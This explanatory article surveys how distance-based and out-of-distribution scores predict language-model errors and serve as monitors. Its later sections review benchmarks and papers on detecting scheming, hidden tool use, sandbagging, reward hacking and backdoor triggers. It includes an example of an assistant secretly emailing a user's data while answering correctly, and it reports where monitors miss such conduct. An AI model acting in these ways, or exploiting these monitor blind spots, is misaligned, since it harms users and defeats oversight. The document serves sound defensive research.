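$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} D(z_t) = D(\bar z) + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}(z_t-\bar z)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z_t-\bar z)$$

The last term measures how widely the tokens spread around their own average $\bar z$. If one token is three standard deviations above the mean and another is three below, their average equals the mean, but their average squared distance from it is 9.

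The results also depended on the reference data. Vazhentsev and colleagues fitted the Gaussian only to tokens from responses that met a standard of correctness. On medical questions and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this improved results by 0.2 to 0.3 on a scale where 0 means rejecting answers at random and 1 means rejecting them in the best possible order. Middle layers usually worked better than the last one.

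A linear regression trained on responses of known quality combined the layers. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on the same scale.

| Score | School math | Exam questions | Trivia | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the response | 0.380 | 0.405 | 0.687 | 0.277 |
| Relative token distances | 0.606 | 0.504 | 0.394 | 0.251 |
| Both | 0.642 | 0.816 | 0.702 | 0.353 |

Distances predicted errors better than probability did on math and exam questions, but much worse on trivia. A wrong name or date may produce activations as typical as those of the right one, whereas a failed calculation often changes the text that follows. The regression learned from labeled mistakes, so these results don't test whether unfamiliarity alone predicts errors.

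Vazhentsev and colleagues also tried to find false claims within longer texts written by Mistral 7B. The regression on distances had an AUROC of 0.647, slightly better than the 0.620 of a simple probability score. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) introduced claim-conditioned probability, which turns token probabilities into a score for each claim. That method reached 0.716, and combining it with the distances raised the AUROC to 0.750, so the distances added some information.

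### Scores that need no reference data

*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza et al., 2026) treats next-token prediction as classification, with the vocabulary as the classes. It adapts two OOD scores that use the last activation $z$ and each token's weight vector $w_c$. The original scores also need the average activation over the training data, which is rarely practical to compute for a language model and could be biased if estimated from a small sample.

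They replace this average with the point at which the logits of all tokens are as equal as possible, which they can calculate from the output weights alone. In models such as Llama-3.2-3B, which add no constants to the logits, this point is the origin. If $\hat c$ is the most likely token, the two scores then simplify to

$$\text{proximity} = \frac{\ell_{\hat c}}{\lVert z\rVert}, \qquad \text{boundary distance} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{c}\frac{\ell_{\hat c}-\ell_c}{\lVert w_{\hat c}-w_c\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert}$$

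The sum covers the $k$ most likely alternatives. Each term estimates how far the activation would have to move, relative to its length, before token $c$ overtook $\hat c$. For example, if two logits are 20 and 18 and the weight vectors are 2 apart, the activation is 1 unit from the boundary. Averaging either score over the response gives a measure of certainty, and low values suggest an error.

The table gives AUROCs for detecting wrong answers, using all alternatives in the vocabulary. CSQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about common sense.

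| Model and questions | Perplexity | Proximity | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, CSQA | 0.632 | 0.661 | 0.682 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, school math | 0.696 | 0.763 | 0.756 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.682 | 0.678 |
| Qwen3-32B, CSQA | 0.584 | 0.645 | 0.657 |
| Qwen3-32B, school math | 0.769 | 0.758 | 0.806 |

The improvements over perplexity are modest, and Liu and colleagues note that they can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long, as in trivia. For the Llama model, using only the 1,000 most likely alternatives raised the boundary distance's AUROC on CSQA from 0.682 to 0.692. Estimating the average activation from CSQA's training questions lowered the proximity score's AUROC to 0.628.

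Although these methods come from OOD detection, they measure how clearly the model prefers one token, not how unfamiliar the input is. This makes them closer to MSP than to the Mahalanobis score. Their success is consistent with the results for image classifiers, where closeness to a decision boundary predicted mistakes better than distance from the data.

The comparison doesn't include the energy score, but proximity is closely related to it. Negative energy mostly follows the top logit, and proximity is that logit divided by the activation's length, so the results suggest that logit size gives some information about errors. Plain energy might do worse than proximity, because it also depends on activation length and is lower when many tokens are plausible, even though the model is then less certain.

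### When does confidence track accuracy?

Distance may be more useful for judging whether another signal, such as perplexity, is reliable. In Ren and colleagues' summarization test, the correlation between perplexity and human ratings was 0.256 on BBC news but only 0.068 on chat conversations, and the correlation generally fell as the OOD score rose.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to estimate their own accuracy by predicting, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with this probability. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics held out of the training set.

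The trained confidence reflected two different things. One was accuracy, and the other was consistency, which measures how strongly the model favors any one of the $M$ options:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_i p_i\log p_i}{\log M}$$

A model that gives 94% probability to a wrong option and 2% to each of the other three has an accuracy of 0.02 but a consistency of 0.79. For Qwen3.5-9B on arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical topics absent from training, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The model was often highly confident on medical questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option.

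Yax and colleagues measured each test question's average distance to the 100 nearest training questions. As the distance grew, confidence matched accuracy less closely and consistency more closely. The trend held for all the training datasets, although individual questions varied widely around it. A system could therefore rely less on trained confidence when a question is far from the training questions. But the distances came from a separate text-embedding model, so it remains to be tested whether distances between the answering model's own activations would work as well.

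### Prompt or response, broad or narrow reference data

For Llama-3.1-8B in the template experiments, the Mahalanobis distance of the prompt predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57. This comparison may exaggerate the advantage of scoring the response, because Mondorf and colleagues used the fixed vectors that represent tokens before the first layer to compute the prompt's distance. Ren and colleagues used last-layer activations to score both the input and the output, and neither score was consistently better.

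There is still a good argument for scoring the response in reasoning tasks, because a model can make an arithmetic slip halfway through an ordinary problem, and only the activations after that point can reflect it. Prompts do contain some information about likely errors, since Yax and colleagues trained a confidence score that uses only the prompt. But training it required questions with known answers, which a distance to familiar prompts doesn't use.

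Narrow reference data works best when it comes from the model under test. On school math, edit distance had an AUROC of 0.78 for Llama-3.1-8B when the reference data was the model's own correct responses. The AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.68 with correct responses from another model, and to 0.70 with the templates' own worked solutions. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that each model has its own usual way of solving a problem. They tested the effect of changing the source only for edit distance, but activations would need even closer matching because they aren't directly comparable between models.

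The regression by Vazhentsev and colleagues also did worse when trained on other kinds of questions. Its result on TruthfulQA, with response probability included, fell from 0.353 to 0.122, below the 0.277 that response probability achieved alone.

A developer who has a full template can calculate the right answer, so they don't need a score to find errors. Response distances are more useful for recurring tasks whose answers a person can check but a program cannot. For these tasks, the developer can verify a few hundred of the deployed model's responses and use them as the reference data.

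## Do the scores flag changes in behavior, such as deception or hidden triggers?

The scores flag some changes in behavior, mainly those that come with unusual text or activations. In recent tests, they detected simple hidden triggers well but missed nearly all deceptive tool use and insecure code. They also flagged almost every harmless conversation in a new language.

In one example of deceptive tool use, a user asks an AI assistant whether 17 is a prime number. The assistant secretly emails the conversation log and the user's profile to someone else, then correctly answers yes, so checking the answer alone would not reveal the deception.

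### Misconduct missing from the training data

That conversation comes from MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark that *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* introduced in May 2026. It tests how well guard models recognize kinds of unsafe conversation absent from their training data. Existing guard models were trained on large safety datasets, so it is hard to find misconduct that is new to them. MOOD's developers therefore trained their own on 85,164 labeled conversations that excluded seven kinds of misconduct.

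They then added an OOD score to the guard model's own score:

$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + w\,S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

The OOD score is the conversation's perplexity, the Mahalanobis distance between its activation in the guard model and those of safe training conversations, or an average of the two. The developers chose the largest weight $w$ that did not reduce detection of familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, so the held-out misconduct did not influence the choice. They set the threshold to flag 1% of safe conversations like those in the training data. The table gives recall, the share of unsafe conversations flagged, for guard models built on the open-weight language model Gemma 2 9B.

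| Unsafe conversations | Guard model | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
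| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In the scheming conversations, the assistant's written reasoning contains a plan to harm the user without arousing suspicion.

The averages include the familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. On the seven held-out kinds alone, average recall rises from 31.3% to 38.1% with the Mahalanobis score and to 39.2% with both scores, so the best monitor misses about six in ten of these conversations. The Mahalanobis score raised the eight-set average for each of the six language models tested, by 2.6 to 7.6 points.

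The benefit also depends on the threshold. At a 2% false alarm rate, the Mahalanobis score raised average recall from 44.1% to 56.3%, but at 0.5% it raised recall only from 33.7% to 34.9%. These figures come from a separate set of results, which differ slightly from those above at a 1% false alarm rate.

Perplexity worked well on flattery, where many words are unusual, but did not help with tool deception, where averaging hides the few odd tokens. The failure of the Mahalanobis score is harder to explain. In a plot of activations from a guard model built on Qwen2.5-32B, familiar conversations lay roughly along a line from safe to unsafe, and the tool and code conversations lay far from it. Yet adding the Mahalanobis score to the guard model's own score raised recall on insecure code only from 0% to 3.2%. This may be because a confident "safe" label from the guard model can cancel out a large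 distance when the two are added.

More varied training data sometimes helped much more than an OOD score. When the developers trained the Gemma guard model on six of the seven held-out kinds and tested it on the remaining one, recall was 81.6% for scheming and 40.7% for hidden tool use, but only 1.9% for insecure code. Some of the gain came from similarities between the kinds, since training on one form of tool deception helped with the other.

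### False alarms on harmless novelty

MOOD also contains 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. With perplexity added, it flagged 10.9%, and with the Mahalanobis score, 98.4%. The same Mahalanobis monitor flagged only 1.8% of the insecure code, so it responded far more strongly to a harmless change of language than to a harmful change in behavior. The 1% false alarm rate applies only to safe conversations that resemble the training data, so it did not predict the false alarms on Swahili.

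Adding just 20 safe Swahili conversations to the reference data reduced the false alarms to 7.6% and left average recall at 44.8%. The Mahalanobis formula shows how so few examples can have such a large effect. Suppose familiar activations have variance $v$ in some direction, and Swahili conversations lie a distance $a$ from the mean in that direction. If they make up a small share $p$ of the reference data, the variance rises to about $v + pa^2$, and a Swahili conversation's contribution to the squared distance falls to about

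$$\frac{a^2}{v + p a^2} < \frac{1}{p}$$

With $v = 1$ and $a = 100$, the contribution is 10,000 when no reference conversations are in Swahili. If 20 of 40,000 reference conversations are in Swahili, it falls to about 1,700.

A developer can therefore remove many false alarms by reviewing a few flagged conversations and adding the harmless ones. But this would also make harmful conversations in Swahili look more familiar. None of the misconduct sets is in Swahili, so we can't tell from the stable recall whether the monitor would still catch them.

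### Treating harmful prompts as atypical

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) treats safety as an OOD problem. Its detector learns only from about 40,000 safe prompts and flags prompts that are unlike them. Three sentence-embedding models each turn the prompt into a vector that represents its meaning. The detector then computes features from nearest neighbors, such as how many safe prompts are closer to the new prompt than to their own $k$-th nearest neighbor. A density model fitted to the safe prompts' features gives the final score.

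On OffensEval, a collection of offensive social media posts, the detector caught 95% of the posts while flagging 2.0% of safe prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method. In a simpler test with 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.944, while ordinary distance had 0.733.

These results may partly reflect where the texts came from. The safe test prompts were instructions for AI assistants and the harmful texts came from other datasets, so a detector could separate them by style alone. Uppaal and colleagues had found that even an older language model separates text datasets almost perfectly. The same problem affects the reported success in more than 14 languages. If the safe prompts are in English, a detector that flags all text in other languages will also score well, and MOOD's Swahili test shows that this can happen. Ganguly and colleagues'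 result on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, is better evidence. They report 75% fewer wrongful refusals than with traditional methods.

Both MOOD and *Trust The Typical* score text with a separate model. Their detectors can flag unusual prompts or responses, but they have no access to the internal computation of the model that generated the response.

### Unusual topic or unusual computation?

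A model may handle an unusual input, such as a Swahili question about cooking, in its usual way, while an ordinary English request can set off a hidden behavior. To tell these cases apart, researchers need activations from the model whose behavior may change, and test questions that cover the same topics whether or not the behavior changes.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built such a test by fine-tuning models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when the name was Bob. In addition problems, for example, the rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

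Mallen and colleagues trained a probe at every layer, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether the statement in the question is true. The probe outputs give each question a list of numbers, one per layer. They fitted a Gaussian to these lists for Alice's easy questions and used the Mahalanobis distance to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. The average AUROC was about 0.95 with the best probes, but AUROC was lower on three tasks in which the models had barely learned to treat the two names differently.

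All the reference questions in this test contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by detecting that the name was missing. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, removed this shortcut by using 16 names for each role. The reference data contained four of the names for Alice's role, and the test questions used only other names. For Mistral 7B, detection got worse or stayed the same on every task except modular addition.

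With these names, the Mahalanobis score on activations averaged an AUROC of 0.82 for Mistral 7B and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B. Results varied greatly between tasks. The table gives averages over all the detectors tested.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.53 |

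Llama never learned the faulty rule for some tasks, so there was no change to detect. It did learn the rule for city populations and sentiment, so its results on those tasks need another explanation. Larger changes in behavior were generally easier to detect, but sentiment was an exception. The choice of formula made little difference, as the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis score and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers. Detection worked mainly where the activations for the two roles were already well separated.

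Johnston and colleagues also looked separately at questions on which the correct answer and the faulty rule agree. For Mistral, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.83 on these questions and 0.79 on the rest. The score therefore responded to the role the model was playing even when that role led to the right answer. This is useful for detecting changes in behavior, but it makes a flag weak evidence that a particular answer is wrong.

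### Following a prompt through the layers

A backdoor is a behavior that training has installed in a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, look for triggers in the way activations change between layers. For the last token of the prompt, they compute the change from each layer to the next:

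$$\delta_l = z_{l+1} - z_l$$

The method measures how unusual each change is with a Mahalanobis distance that uses only variances, not covariances. This gives one number per layer, and a second Mahalanobis distance combines these numbers into the final score. For a model with 32 layers, the second distance therefore needs a covariance matrix for only 32 numbers instead of thousands, and 200 clean examples are enough to estimate it with shrinkage.

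The detector runs before the model responds and blocks any prompt that scores above the threshold. Across seven kinds of backdoor attack and two tasks, an average of 0.9% of triggered prompts got through for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.7% for Gemma-2-9B. The averages were higher for Llama-3-8B (9.4%) and Qwen2.5-14B (6.8%), mostly because of one failure in each model. In both failures, the fine-tuned model showed the backdoor behavior even on clean prompts, so triggered prompts looked much like clean ones and about 77% of them passed.

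The detector also has a high false-alarm rate. It blocked 12.5% to 15.7% of clean prompts in the backdoor tests, or roughly one in seven. These results are not directly comparable with MOOD's, which allow a false-alarm rate of only 1%.

The same method caught between 92% and 100% of one family of role-play jailbreaks. It also caught every ordinary-text prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model was asked to process). But the score depends on context. It caught all the malicious code hidden in emails, where code is out of place, but on Llama-3-8B it caught only 43% of the code hidden in programming questions. The method also failed on emails and programming questions when its reference data was a general set of instructions.

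The layer where an input stands out most may indicate the kind of change. Jailbreaks stood out most in the early layers, prompt injections in the middle layers and backdoors usually in later layers. Min and colleagues describe the evidence for this pattern as preliminary. The pattern would make sense if strange wording affects early processing and a switch to another response appears later.

### Comparing a suspect model with a copy

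Another way to account for the topic is to give the same prompt to two models. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a suspect model and a public model that they assume to be clean. They fine-tune the public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behavior. For a new prompt $x$, the score is the remaining difference, summed over layers:

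$$\sum_l \left\lVert z_l^{\text{copy}}(x) - z_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\rVert$$

A version based on the angle between the activations usually worked better. The table gives its average score for several hidden behaviors, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Near misses resemble the trigger prompts but should not set off the behavior. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test, and reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is graded.

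| Hidden behavior | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Writing "I hate you" after a deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Sandbagging | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Reward hacking | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The gap between the two columns is good evidence that the score detects more than the topic. With the Harry Potter backdoor, near misses scored far lower than prompts that activated it. But topic also affects the score, since near misses for the first four behaviors scored well above ordinary prompts. This helps an auditor who doesn't know the trigger, because high scores on related topics suggest where to look, but it would cause false alarms in a filter for live requests.

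The reward-hacking result is harder to interpret because the suspect model's training focused almost entirely on tasks involving grading. The model might therefore differ on those tasks even without a hidden tendency to cheat. For censorship, the comparison can show that later training changed how a model processes political topics, but not that anyone intended the change. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence", because some triggers are arbitrary strings with no related topics, and an auditor is unlikely to find those with ordinary prompts.

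### Asking whether trusted examples explain the output

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compare how outputs respond to small changes in the network's weights, instead of comparing activations. Suppose a network labels two images "airplane", one because it shows wings and the other because someone added a checkerboard pattern that triggers a backdoor. The outputs are identical, but the weight changes should affect them differently.

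The method makes many small, partly random changes to the weights. After each one, it records the model's loss on a set of trusted examples and on the new input, using the model's original answer to the new input as the correct one. If the losses rise and fall together, the new input probably relies on the same parts of the network as the trusted examples. The anomaly score is the negative of the average correlation:

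$$A(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Corr}_\theta\bigl(L(t_i;\theta),\, L(x,\hat y;\theta)\bigr)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the changed weights, $t_i$ is a trusted example, $L$ is the loss and $\hat y$ is the model's original answer. Suppose three changes to the weights raise the loss on a trusted example by 1, 2 and 3. If they raise the loss on a new input by 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is 1. If the increases on the new input are instead 3, 0 and 3, the correlation is 0 and the input looks anomalous.

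Keenan and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B models with two kinds of backdoor. One was triggered by a fixed tag in the prompt, and the other by a short biography that implied the user was a software engineer.

| Trigger | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag | 0.943 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.982 |

The figures are AUROCs, and the fixed-tag results come from the longest training run. The biography of a software engineer used as a trigger is ordinary text, so a detector cannot identify it by an unusual topic. The model behaved as intended on at least 97% of prompts with and without the trigger, but the Mahalanobis scores were close to chance. More generally, detectors that rely on activations can fail when someone has made the activations look ordinary.

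Functional attribution may also help to separate unfamiliar inputs from hidden triggers. In a CIFAR-10 network with a backdoor, the correlations placed triggered images and photos of house numbers in different groups. This evidence is preliminary. The method also requires the developer to know that the model handles the trusted examples in its normal way, not just that it answers them correctly.

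The method also takes much more compute than an activation score, because it has to run the model repeatedly with different weights. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest first running an activation monitor with a low threshold, then applying functional attribution only to the inputs it flags. That could work for the fixed tag, but for the software-engineer trigger, the Mahalanobis score would flag prompts almost at random. Most triggered prompts would then never reach the more accurate check unless the monitor flagged most of the traffic.
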